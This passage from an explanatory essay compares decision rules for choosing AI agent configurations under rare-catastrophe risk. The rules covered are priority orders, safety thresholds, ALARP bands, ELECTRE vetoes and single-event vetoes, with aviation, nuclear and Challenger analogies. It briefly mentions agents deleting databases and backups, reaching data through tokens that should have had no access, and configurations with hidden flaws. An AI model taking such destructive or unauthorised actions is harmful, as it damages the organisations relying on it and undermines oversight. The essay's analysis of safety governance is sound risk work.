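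With two measures, the error is at least limited, because the chosen option's catastrophe rate can't exceed the lowest by more than ε. Razzaq and colleagues show that this guarantee fails with three or more. Suppose an organisation ranks catastrophes first, leaks of private data second and success third, with tolerances of 1 in 50,000 for catastrophes and 1 in 1,000 for leaks. It has two candidates:

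| Candidate | Catastrophe rate | Leak rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 in 200 | 80% |
| Y | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

The strict rule selects X, which never causes a catastrophe. With the tolerances, Y is close enough to X on catastrophes to stay in the comparison. X is then eliminated because it leaks more than Y by more than the tolerance allows. The organisation ends up with Y, which is worse on the most important measure and almost useless. The rule doesn't limit how bad the result can be on the last measure, so tolerances that look harmless separately need testing together.

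A fixed aspiration level avoids both the cycle and the dependence on other options. The organisation decides in advance what catastrophe rate is good enough and treats all configurations that achieve it as equally safe. If t is that rate, the organisation compares configurations by max(p, t) first and success rate second. With t set at 1 in 5,000, B, C and D count as equally safe, and B is chosen for its higher success rate. This gives the same result as a threshold rule whenever some configuration meets the limit. If none does, the threshold rule rejects them all, while the aspiration rule picks the safest.

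### Comparisons with weighted sums

Two studies from September 2026 compare priority orders with weighted sums, though neither involves rare catastrophes or language-model agents. Jia and How simulated a delivery robot on 60 routes, three times with each method. The priority order put avoiding steps the robot couldn't climb first and keeping off lawns second. The robot's existing planner proposed 16 paths at a time.

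In the full method, the researchers adjusted each path to avoid lawns without worsening obstacle avoidance, then filtered the paths in order of priority, with tolerances. They also tested the filter on unadjusted paths. For the weighted sum, they tried 12 settings on seven routes and used the best three.

| Method | Routes completed (of 60) | Distance on lawns per route | Failures at high steps | Distance driven per route |
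|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing planner | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 12.0 | 27.2 m |
| Priority filter alone | 48.0 | 7.01 m | 9.0 | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sum (three settings) | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 m |
| Priority order, adjusted paths | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 2.0 | 36.9 m |

The full method did best on both priorities and completed the most routes, though it drove about 9 metres further. But most of its advantage came from creating better paths. An organisation choosing among finished configurations can't improve its options this way, so its situation is closer to using the filter alone, which helped much less. The delivery test also didn't include a weighted choice among the same unadjusted paths, so it doesn't show which rule picks better from a fixed list.

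Jia and How attribute the weighted sum's poor result to variation between routes. A long route can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that puts avoiding obstacles first on one route may fail to do so on another. When they tested robot arms on tasks with more uniform costs, the weighted sum matched the priority method, but only with careful tuning. In one task, the weighted sum succeeded every time at a weight of 1, 90% of the time at weights of 10 to 1,000, and no more than 45% at 0.01 or below. The priority method succeeded every time at settings from 1 to 1,000.

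An AI agent's tasks vary in a similar way, since a mistake in a draft does far less harm than a mistake in a payment. This is a good reason not to use one L for every task, but an organisation can still weigh average performance against safety, because L represents a real loss that it can estimate separately for each kind of task.

Kieu, Do and To (2026), in *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation*, compared a strict priority order with a published weighted formula on 48 invented scheduling problems. The priority order first minimised the number of extra caregivers each patient had to see, then minimised overtime, and then maximised how well caregivers suited the services they provided. It did better than the formula on both of the first two measures in 42 problems and was never worse on either. Suitability was lower in all 48 problems, by a median of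 6.3%.

Part of this result is automatic, because the priority order can't do worse than the weighted formula on the measure it ranks first. The size of the trade-off is more informative. The median schedule had 5.5 fewer extra caregivers and 12 fewer units of overtime, which seems worth a 6.3% loss of suitability if continuity of care matters most.

Raising the weights brought the weighted formula closer to the priority order. The two gave identical results in 8 problems when both penalties were multiplied by 4, and in 25 problems when both were multiplied by 8. Kieu and colleagues tested no higher weights. All their measures are whole numbers with upper limits, so large enough weights would reproduce the priority order in every problem.

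Strict priority worked well here partly because ties were common. Many schedules shared the lowest possible number of extra caregivers, which left room to improve the other measures. Swapping the first two priorities changed the result in only 3 problems. An organisation choosing among four configurations with four different catastrophe rates has no such room, because only one has the lowest rate. The study therefore supports strict priority more for choosing among thousands of possible plans, such as the order in which an agent carries out its steps, than for choosing the agent itself.

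### Training agents in order of priority

Developers can also use a priority order to train an agent. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. The lexicographic version optimises one objective at a time, starting with the most important, and treats what it has already achieved on earlier objectives as a constraint. Skalse and colleagues developed general methods of this kind in 2022. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which uses their method as one of its benchmarks, points out that ordinary training with several safety constraints can fail when the constraints conflict, because without a priority order nothing determines which one should give way.

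These methods often relax the strict order. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller for robots or vehicles from recorded data, first to minimise safety costs and then to maximise performance. In the second stage, a penalty grows whenever safety costs exceed a fixed budget. This is closer to a threshold rule, because the controller has to stay within the budget rather than at the minimum it reached in the first stage. The paper reports fewer safety violations and better performance than methods that handle both goals together. However, it measures safety by expected total cost and caps the cost of each step, so the measure could understate a rare disaster.

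Turning a priority order into a single reward can also go wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write scientific ideas and scores them on five primary and four secondary checklist items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets, which is supposed to encourage progress early in training. An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore gets 7, while an idea that meets all nine gets only 5. Weighting each primary item 5 and each secondary item 1 would preserve the order, because four secondary items could never outweigh one primary item.

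## How does a safety threshold choose, and where should the line be?

The threshold rule picks the best-performing configuration whose catastrophe rate is no higher than a set limit. It is most useful when an organisation knows roughly how many catastrophes it could survive but can't agree on how bad each one would be. The organisation still has to trade performance against safety, because any limit implies how much performance it would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Limiting the catastrophe rate per run also doesn't control the total harm, which depends on the number of runs.

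### The rule as an optimisation problem

Let s(x) be the success rate of configuration x, p(x) its catastrophe rate and t the limit. The organisation's problem is to:

maximise s(x), subject to p(x) ≤ t

The economist Herbert Simon described a looser version of the threshold rule in the 1950s and called it satisficing. He argued that people rarely have the time or information to find the best option, so they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that reaches that level. Someone selling a house, for example, may accept the first offer above a certain price. An organisation using the threshold rule satisfices only on safety, and still looks for the best performer among the configurations that are safe enough.

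In 1959, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints, which require a plan to meet some condition with at least a stated probability. A safety limit has this form, since each run must avoid a catastrophe with a probability of at least 1 − t. The epsilon-constraint method, which Yacov Haimes and two colleagues proposed in 1971, keeps one objective and turns the others into limits. Tightening the limit step by step then finds each option on the Pareto frontier in turn:

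| Limit on the catastrophe rate | Choice | Value given up per run, compared with the row above | Price per catastrophe avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or looser | A | – | – |
| 1 in 10,000 up to just under 1 in 1,000 | B | $0.60 | $667 |
| 1 in 100,000 up to just under 1 in 10,000 | C | $1.40 | $15,556 |
| Under 1 in 100,000 | D | $6.00 | $600,000 |

Every limit within a row gives the same result. With these four candidates, limits of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 lead to the same choice, but tightening the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000 replaces B with C.

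The organisation can select any option on the frontier by setting the limit at that option's catastrophe rate. No other option within the limit performs better, because one that did would dominate the chosen option and keep it off the frontier. The organisation can therefore select configuration F with a threshold, but not with any set of weights.

Developers face the same choice of method when they train an agent. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out that weighing safety against other goals doesn't guarantee a safe result, because the result depends on the weights. They impose safety as a limit instead. They also note that an agent can be the best of the safe ones even if an unsafe agent beats it on every performance goal.

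The order of the steps therefore matters. Suppose A is both faster and more successful than B. If the organisation discards B for that reason and then applies a limit of 1 in 5,000, it has to discard A too and settle for C. Discarding dominated options first is safe only if the comparison includes the catastrophe rate.

### The price of a limit

Moving the limit from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000 switches the choice from B to C. Over 100,000 runs, the organisation completes 14,000 fewer tasks, worth $140,000, and avoids 9 catastrophes. That is $1.40 a run, or $15,556 for each catastrophe avoided, which is the loss per catastrophe at which B and C break even.

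A standard way to solve a problem with a limit is to replace the limit with a penalty. Each configuration gets the score:

10s − λ(p − t)

λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Since λt is the same for every configuration, this score ranks them exactly as the weighted rule does when L equals λ. If the options varied continuously, the right λ would be the rate at which the organisation gained value by loosening the limit, which is why economists call it a shadow price. With four configurations the gains come in jumps, so each choice follows from a range of λ values, just as it does from a range of L values.

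A threshold and a weight that lead to the same choice today may lead to different choices once A improves. With a limit of 1 in 5,000, choosing B over A now costs $667 per catastrophe avoided, but would cost $1,778 if A completed every task. The limit keeps the catastrophe rate down even as this price rises, whereas a fixed L keeps the price constant and lets the catastrophe rate rise.

Martin Weitzman compared these two approaches in 1974, using pollution as an example. A regulator who is unsure what it costs to cut pollution can either cap the quantity or tax each unit. The cap is better if each extra unit does much more harm than the last, and the tax is better if every unit does about the same harm. By this reasoning, a threshold suits an organisation that would go bankrupt at the sixtieth catastrophe, and a weight suits one that loses about the same amount from each catastrophe.

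### Runs, years and organisations

Over 10,000 runs, B has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and C has about a 10% chance. Both meet a limit of 1 in 5,000 per run, and a configuration exactly at that limit would have an 86% chance. An organisation that wants the chance of any catastrophe in N independent runs to be at most q needs a much tighter limit:

p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^(1/N), which is about q/N when q is small

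If the accepted chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is 10%, the failure rate per run can be at most about 1 in 95,000, so C just passes. If the accepted chance is 5%, the limit is about 1 in 195,000, and only D passes.

An organisation that could survive a certain number of catastrophes should set its limit well below that number. Suppose it makes 100,000 runs a year and could survive at most 30 catastrophes. If it allowed an expected 30, it would have a 45% chance of suffering more than 30. To keep that chance under 1 in 1,000, it should allow an expected 16 at most, or 1 in 6,250 runs. Of A and B, only B meets this limit. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, and the limit should be tighter if all copies share a flaw.

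A per-run limit stays the same however much the organisation uses the agent, so the total risk it allows grows with use. That makes some sense because the benefits grow too, but the organisation's reserves may not. An annual limit of one expected catastrophe allows up to 10,000 runs of B or 100,000 runs of C. Under that limit, an organisation using B would have to switch to C if its use grew from 8,000 runs a year to 50,000, even though neither configuration had changed.

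A yearly limit also has to specify whose runs count. If ten teams each make 4,000 runs of B, each team expects 0.4 catastrophes a year and meets a limit of 0.5 per team, but the organisation expects 4. Applying the limit of 0.5 to the whole organisation would require a catastrophe rate of at most 1 in 80,000 runs, which would mean choosing C. A per-team limit is also easy to evade, because a team that exceeds it can split in two.

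None of these limits protects a particular customer. If the organisation makes 100,000 runs of C in a year and half of them are for one customer, that customer has a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe, while a customer with 50 runs has a 1 in 2,000 chance. An organisation that wants to limit the risk to each customer needs a separate annual limit for each one.

Limits on single steps can mislead in a similar way. Li and colleagues distinguish limits on each step from cumulative limits over a whole task. If each step in a 20-step run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, the whole run has a chance of about 1 in 5,000.

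### Aviation

In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), Rabanser and colleagues' figure of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. A catastrophic failure condition is a way the aircraft's systems could fail and kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane.

The number came from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that systems caused 10% of them. That gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

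An organisation could divide its own limit in the same way. If it wants a total catastrophe rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and identifies 20 ways the agent could cause a catastrophe, it can allow each a rate of at most 1 in 200,000. The total stays within the limit only if the list is complete, which is harder to ensure for an agent with a command line than for a hydraulic system.

The FAA also sets separate limits for less serious failures. It allows conditions that could seriously injure or kill a few people about once per 10 million flight hours, and conditions that significantly reduce safety margins about once per 100,000 hours. The permitted rate falls by a factor of 100 with each step in severity. An organisation could likewise set separate limits for a deleted database and a refundable payment, so it wouldn't have to decide whether the payment counts as a catastrophe.

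Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single component can fail, however unlikely, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. The FAA counts several failures as one if the designer can't show that they are independent. PocketOS's system would have failed this test, because one command erased both the live database and its backups. Such a requirement helps most when the estimated rates are unreliable, because it doesn't depend on them.

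### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, shows how much depends on the unit. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000, without a unit. In the standard, the unit depends on how often the system has to act. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, sets out the limits for systems that have to act no more than once a year and for those that have to act more often:

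| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Often needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Under 1 in 10 | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Under 1 in 100 | Under 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 100 million |

The SIL 4 range for a rarely needed system runs from 1 failure in 100,000 demands to a limit of 1 in 10,000. As an hourly rate, 1 in 100,000 is the limit for SIL 1, the weakest level. An organisation that copied "1 in 100,000" without its unit could adopt the wrong standard.

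These levels apply to a protective function, such as an emergency shut-off, not to the whole plant. The accident rate is the rate at which dangerous situations arise multiplied by the chance that the protection fails. The same arithmetic applies to an agent. Suppose the organisation adds a check that blocks 99% of A's catastrophic actions and no useful ones. A's catastrophe rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, as low as C's, while A still succeeds on 90% of tasks. A then dominates both B and C. When a configuration performs well but exceeds a safety limit, the organisation should look for such a check before rejecting the configuration or changing the limit.

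### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) derived its safety goals from risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from all other accidents, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the nearby population's risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The NRC set these goals in a policy statement, not a regulation, though they influenced its decisions on upgrades to existing plants.

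Anchoring a limit this way avoids the need to justify an absolute number. An organisation could compare an agent with the employees who would otherwise do the work. If employees cause a catastrophe in 1 in 20,000 comparable tasks, a limit at that level would exclude B and select C. The comparison needs reliable records of human mistakes, and the limit may be too lenient if the agent does far more tasks than the employees ever did.

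A separate NRC goal is to keep the frequency of reactor core damage at or below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. At exactly that rate, 100 reactors would have one such accident every 100 years on average. In 2000, the NRC rejected a proposal from its own advisers to make this a fundamental goal.

The NRC's newer Part 53 rules give applicants more influence over where the line is set. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), applicants propose their own risk measures and performance objectives, then must show how their design protects the public. This suits unfamiliar reactor designs, but applicants have an interest in choosing objectives that their design can meet. An organisation has the same problem if it lets the team building an agent propose the agent's safety limit.

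### A middle band where costs count

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, combines fixed limits with a comparison of costs and risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, explains why it uses both. Weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on the risk that one person may have to bear. Fixed limits alone tend to make people plan for unrealistic worst cases, at disproportionate cost. HSE therefore divides risks into three bands:

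| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Over 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop the activity or reduce the risk, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Under 1 in 1 million | Usually no further action |

HSE proposed that an event killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years at any one major industrial activity. It based this limit on an industrial site at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE counts all of one company's chemical plants at a location as a single activity, so a company can't meet the limit by classifying its plants as separate activities.

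In the middle band, the test is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces it to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ALARP can therefore require a measure that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject because its cost exceeds its benefit. HSE gives no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it accepts a higher ratio when the initial risk is larger.

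Suppose an organisation treats any catastrophe rate above 1 in 5,000 as unacceptable and any rate below 1 in 1 million as broadly acceptable. It estimates that a catastrophe would cost $5,000. Configuration A is unacceptable. B is in the middle band, and moving to C would cost $15,556 per catastrophe avoided, about three times the expected saving. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore keep B. Under ALARP, the organisation has to move to C unless it can show that a cost three times the saving is grossly disproportionate. Moving from C to D would cost 120 times the saving, which is surely grossly disproportionate.

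In the middle band, ALARP therefore works like the weighted rule with L multiplied by the highest ratio the organisation accepts. If it accepts a ratio of four, L is effectively $20,000 and C is best. HSE also gives safety a monetary value in its cost-benefit analyses, which in 2001 was about £1 million for preventing a death, and more for risks that people especially fear.

HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, the death rate among British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. A limit of 1 in 5,000 would also rarely change the choice in the example, because it excludes only A, and the weighted rule would choose A only if L were below $667. The limit is still worth having because it protects against a serious underestimate of L.

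### Objections to a fixed line

The threshold rule treats configurations just on either side of the line very differently. Suppose configuration G succeeds on 95% of tasks and causes a catastrophe in 1 run in 4,900. A limit of 1 in 5,000 excludes it, although its catastrophe rate is only 2% over the limit. The FAA may therefore accept a calculated rate up to three times the nominal limit for catastrophic failures.

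A steep penalty above the line is a more systematic solution. If K is the extra penalty, the score is:

10s − Lp − K × max(p − t, 0)

With L at $5,000 and K at $100,000, G is worth $8.07 a run and B is worth $7.90, so the organisation would choose G. A is far over the limit and scores about −$76. The disadvantage is that someone has to choose K, and people whose preferred configuration fails will argue for a lower one. A hard limit is cruder but harder to dispute, and it makes sense where the harm jumps at a particular point, as it does at bankruptcy.

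Under this rule, being safer than the limit requires also doesn't count in an option's favour. The simplest remedy is the mixed method in the Government Analysis Function's guide, which applies a limit first and then weighs the remaining options. With a limit of 1 in 5,000, B and C both qualify. With L at $20,000, B is worth $6.40 a run and C $6.80, so the organisation chooses C.

Regulators disagree about how much safety to require beyond the limit. In July 2026, the NRC proposed dropping its requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", while leaving the dose limits unchanged. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the requirement gave reactor designers a moving target because people disagree about what is reasonable. Britain is keeping its middle band but reconsidering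 the ratio. The law firm Burges Salmon argues that the test should be whether a measure is proportionate, not whether it is grossly disproportionate. In the example, that change would remove most of the pressure to move from B to C.

Nieh's complaint is weaker for an organisation choosing an agent. If the organisation states its own L, it knows exactly how much credit extra safety will get, whereas a reactor designer has to guess what a regulator will think reasonable.

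Sometimes no configuration meets the limit. Mathematicians often rule this out by assuming the Slater condition, that at least one option meets every limit with room to spare. Li and colleagues' main training methods also require knowing such an option in advance, for example a cautious driving program that follows strict speed limits. In the example, D always meets the limit. Without D, a limit of 1 in 200,000 would leave the organisation with nothing to deploy.

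If every agent fails the threshold, the organisation learns that it needs to restrict permissions or add checks. But some risk remains if people do the work instead, because people delete databases too. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more. The organisation should therefore include its current way of working among the options and compare its catastrophe rate with those of the agents.

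The hardest problem is pressure to move the line when a strong performer fails to meet it. HSE describes its limits as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, which leaves room for judgment and lobbying. Pressure can also make the line stricter. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) blames excessive caution in the nuclear industry on a gradual shift in how people interpreted HSE's bands. It criticises a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for public radiation exposure from nuclear sites, when the average person receives 2.6 from all sources. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, but it is not reviewing the legal dose limits or the bands.

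The government also wants to build more reactors, so it is not neutral about what counts as excessive. But changing a limit can be justified. HSE accepts weaker controls when evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought. Similarly, an organisation could reasonably loosen its limit after a supplier adds a 48-hour delay to deletions, but not because the success rate has risen, since a higher success rate doesn't show that the hazard is less dangerous.

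An organisation can make such arguments easier to settle by fixing the limit before testing and requiring anyone who wants to change it to state the price this would put on each catastrophe. Raising the limit from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000 to admit A would earn $60,000 over 100,000 runs and cause 90 more catastrophes. A manager who proposed this would have to argue that a deleted database costs less than $667.

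## When should one bad result rule a configuration out?

A single catastrophe in testing is a good reason to reject a configuration if the organisation believed that one couldn't happen. If the organisation already expected an occasional catastrophe, one event is weak evidence against the configuration. Under a rule that rejects every configuration with a bad result, whether a configuration passes would then depend heavily on luck and on the number of test runs. Someone also has to enforce the rule, and it gives little protection if that person is also responsible for the release date.

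### Three kinds of veto

People use the word "veto" for three different arrangements, and each differs from a limit on an estimated catastrophe rate.

A score veto, the veto rule defined at the start, applies when an option has a bad result on one measure. If that measure is the catastrophe rate and the cutoff is fixed, the veto has the same effect as a threshold. It differs from a threshold when it depends on how far one option falls behind another.

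An event veto rules out a configuration after one catastrophe in testing. The veto doesn't depend on an estimated rate, so one catastrophe in 100,000 runs rules out a configuration just as one in 100 does.

A person or committee with blocking power can stop a configuration that meets every numerical limit. They can act on information that no measurement covers, such as an engineer's doubts about a supplier's interface. A superior may be able to overrule them.

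### The veto in ELECTRE

The best-known formal veto is in ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, traces the approach to difficulties with weighted scores in practical problems. In the oldest version, ELECTRE I, the analyst compares options in pairs. Option x outranks option y, meaning that there is a good enough case for calling x at least as good as y, if it passes two tests:

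- Concordance: the measures on which x is at least as good as y have a combined weight of at least s, the concordance level. All the weights together add up to 1.
- Non-discordance: x is not worse than y on any measure by more than that measure's veto threshold, v.

A measure's weight counts in full whether x leads on it by 1 percentage point or by 80, so the weights don't set how large a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another.

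*ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of what a veto adds to a comparison of averages. One option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4 on four equally weighted criteria, and another scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 against 8.100, but scores 3.1 points lower on the last criterion. A veto threshold of 3 therefore prevents it from outranking the second, however much it improves on the other criteria.

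Suppose the organisation weights success at 0.6 and safety at 0.4, and sets the concordance level at 0.6. It also sets a veto threshold of 0.0005 on the catastrophe rate, or 50 extra catastrophes in 100,000 runs.

| Claim | Weight in favour | Extra catastrophe rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is at least as good as B | 0.6 | 0.0009 | Vetoed |
| A is at least as good as C | 0.6 | 0.00099 | Vetoed |
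| A is at least as good as D | 0.6 | 0.001 | Vetoed |
| B is at least as good as C | 0.6 | 0.00009 | Holds |
| B is at least as good as D | 0.6 | 0.0001 | Holds |
| C is at least as good as D | 0.6 | 0.00001 | Holds |
| Any safer option is at least as good as a more capable one | 0.4 | None | Too little weight |

B outranks C and D. The veto prevents A from outranking anything, but nothing outranks A either, because safety alone doesn't have enough weight. The method selects the smallest set of options that don't outrank one another and that together outrank all the rest. Here, that set is A and B. Figueira and colleagues call two such options incomparable. They aren't tied, because there isn't a good enough case that either is at least as good as the other, so the organisation needs another rule to choose between them.

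An ELECTRE veto therefore blocks the claim that A is as good as B, but it doesn't eliminate A. Making the veto stricter even leaves more options on the list:

| Veto threshold on the catastrophe rate | Options that remain |
|---|---|
| None | A |
| 0.0005 | A, B |
| 0.00005 | A, B, C |
| 0.000005 | A, B, C, D |

With the strictest threshold, one option outranks another only if it dominates it, so the whole Pareto frontier remains. Without a veto, A outranks every other option because the weight on success is enough by itself. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) makes the same point about countries, which can win most of their pairwise comparisons despite a very poor score on one indicator.

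A veto on differences has the same weakness as a pairwise tolerance, because small steps can add up to a change that the veto would block. Suppose configuration F succeeds on 86% of tasks and has a catastrophe rate halfway between those of A and B. Moving from B to F, or from F to A, adds only 0.00045 to the catastrophe rate, so F outranks B and A outranks F, but the veto stops A from outranking B.

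ELECTRE III, a later version, makes the veto gradual. Opposition to a claim starts at one threshold and becomes total at the veto threshold. If d is the strength of the opposition on a single measure, c is the weight in favour, and d is greater than c, then:

credibility = c × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − c)

Suppose opposition starts at a difference of 0.0001 and becomes total at 0.0005. The claim that F is at least as good as B then meets opposition of 0.875, and its credibility is 0.6 × 0.125 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.19. An organisation that required a credibility of at least 0.5 would reject the claim, so it wouldn't take the first step.

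To eliminate A outright, the organisation has to compare it with a fixed standard, as ELECTRE TRI does when it sorts options into categories. Sorting methods compare each option with reference profiles, independently of the other options (Ersek Uyanık, 2023, *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*). Suppose the profile for "fit to deploy" is a success rate of 60% and a catastrophe rate of 1 in 5,000, with the same weights and veto threshold as before. A's catastrophe rate exceeds the profile's by 0.0008, so the veto keeps A out of the category. D is also excluded because it completes too few tasks, while B and C qualify.

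The actual safety limit is a catastrophe rate of 7 in 10,000, which is looser than the profile's rate because the veto threshold is added to it. A configuration with a catastrophe rate of 1 in 2,000 would also qualify if it succeeded on 60% of tasks, because success has enough weight and the catastrophe rate is too close to the profile's to trigger a veto. An organisation that wants a limit of 1 in 5,000 would do better to use a threshold rule.

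Bouyssou describes a way to set the veto threshold. The analyst imagines two options. The first is better on every measure except one, where it is among the worst and the second is among the best. If people still accept the first as at least as good overall, that measure needs no veto. Otherwise, the analyst narrows the gap on that measure until they accept it, and sets the threshold slightly above that gap.

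ELECTRE adds little when the choice depends only on average performance and safety. With two measures, the vote depends only on which one has enough weight to win by itself. Figueira and colleagues say ELECTRE methods work better with more than five criteria, and they generally prefer other methods when every criterion is quantitative, unless the user wants to limit compensation. ELECTRE would be more useful to an organisation that also had to compare cost, speed, privacy, ease of auditing and supplier reliability.

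### One catastrophe in testing

An event veto needs no weights. The organisation tests each configuration and eliminates any that causes a catastrophe. If runs are independent, the chance of elimination is:

| Configuration | 300 runs | 3,000 runs | 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| B | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| C | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 3,000 runs, A has a 5% chance of not being ruled out. If the organisation deploys the best performer that is not ruled out, it chooses B 70% of the time, C 24%, A 5% and D less than 1%. If it knew the true rates of bad results, it would choose B every time under a limit of 1 in 5,000.

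The rule gets stricter as the number of runs increases. A configuration with a catastrophe rate of about 1 in 4,300 has an even chance of surviving 3,000 runs. To have the same chance over 30,000 runs, its rate would have to be about 1 in 43,000. In a long enough test only D survives, as under the safety-first rule.

If one catastrophe rules a configuration out, more thorough testing counts against it unless every candidate gets the same number of runs. Suppliers then have an incentive to test as little as possible. Suppose A's supplier reports 300 runs and B's reports 30,000. There is a 70% chance that A survives and B doesn't, although B's catastrophe rate is ten times lower.

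Even with a fixed number of runs, a team can improve a configuration's chance of passing by monitoring it less closely. If the monitoring misses half of all catastrophes, A's chance of completing 3,000 runs without a detected catastrophe rises from 5% to 22%. Even if the monitoring catches every catastrophe, a team that makes a trivial change after each failure and starts again has a better than even chance of getting A through within 14 attempts.

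A team can also avoid the consequences of an event by classifying it as less serious. In 2024, problems with Boeing's Starliner capsule left two astronauts on the International Space Station for months. NASA didn't classify the flight as a serious mishap at first. According to ClickOrlando (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called this a mistake and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule. He raised the flight's classification to "Type A mishap" in February 2026.

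The organisation can limit these problems by deciding before testing how many runs to do, which tasks to use, what counts as a catastrophe and how to detect one, and by having someone outside the team run the tests. Tolerating one catastrophe helps less because, in 3,000 runs, it would reduce the chance of eliminating B from 26% to 4% but raise the chance of A passing from 5% to 20%. Reliably telling A from B takes more runs, whether the organisation counts catastrophes or calculates a confidence bound on their rate.

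### What one event can reveal

The best argument for an event veto is that one event can show the organisation has misunderstood the agent. Suppose again that C causes catastrophes only if it has a hidden flaw. A single catastrophe proves that the flaw exists and that C's catastrophe rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, which makes it as high as A's. By contrast, one catastrophe in 3,000 runs of B is unsurprising if the organisation already put B's rate at 1 in 10,000.

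The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows what can happen when an organisation sees such an event and carries on. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the manufacturer, Thiokol, calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion, and NASA approved flights based on this margin.

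In June 1985, engineers inspected a nozzle joint from space shuttle flight 51-B and found 0.171 inches of erosion on the main O-ring, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but this one never did. The backup ring held, although it had eroded too. The flight showed that the safety margin rested on a false assumption, so counting it as just one more case of erosion would have been a mistake.

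Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that the result also cast doubt on the similar analysis for the field joints, which connected the sections of each booster. Mulloy had restricted launches because of the nozzle joint but not because of the field joints. A field joint failed on Challenger, killing all seven people on board.

An organisation testing an agent could apply the same distinction. If the agent deletes a database in a way the organisation had anticipated, the organisation should update its estimate of how often this happens. If the agent does it through a route the organisation thought was closed, such as a token that should have had no access, the organisation should withdraw the configuration until someone has explained the event and checked for the same mistake elsewhere. A repair produces a new configuration, so earlier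 clean runs are only partial evidence about it.

This requires judgment, which commercial pressure can influence. NASA's written definition of a "launch constraint" required a problem to stay open until someone had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the flight. Mulloy told the commission that a constraint meant presenting the data at the review before each flight. He waived the constraint for every later flight. In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the problem while it was still working on a solution. The engineer who wrote the request was asked why and replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague said they rejected the proposal.

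The Presidential Commission also found that senior officials responsible for approving Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or its six consecutive waivers. An automatic rule would have stopped flights in the summer of 1985. That would have been expensive and might have grounded the shuttle for longer than necessary, but no project manager could have waived the rule without senior officials finding out.

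### Who should be able to block a release

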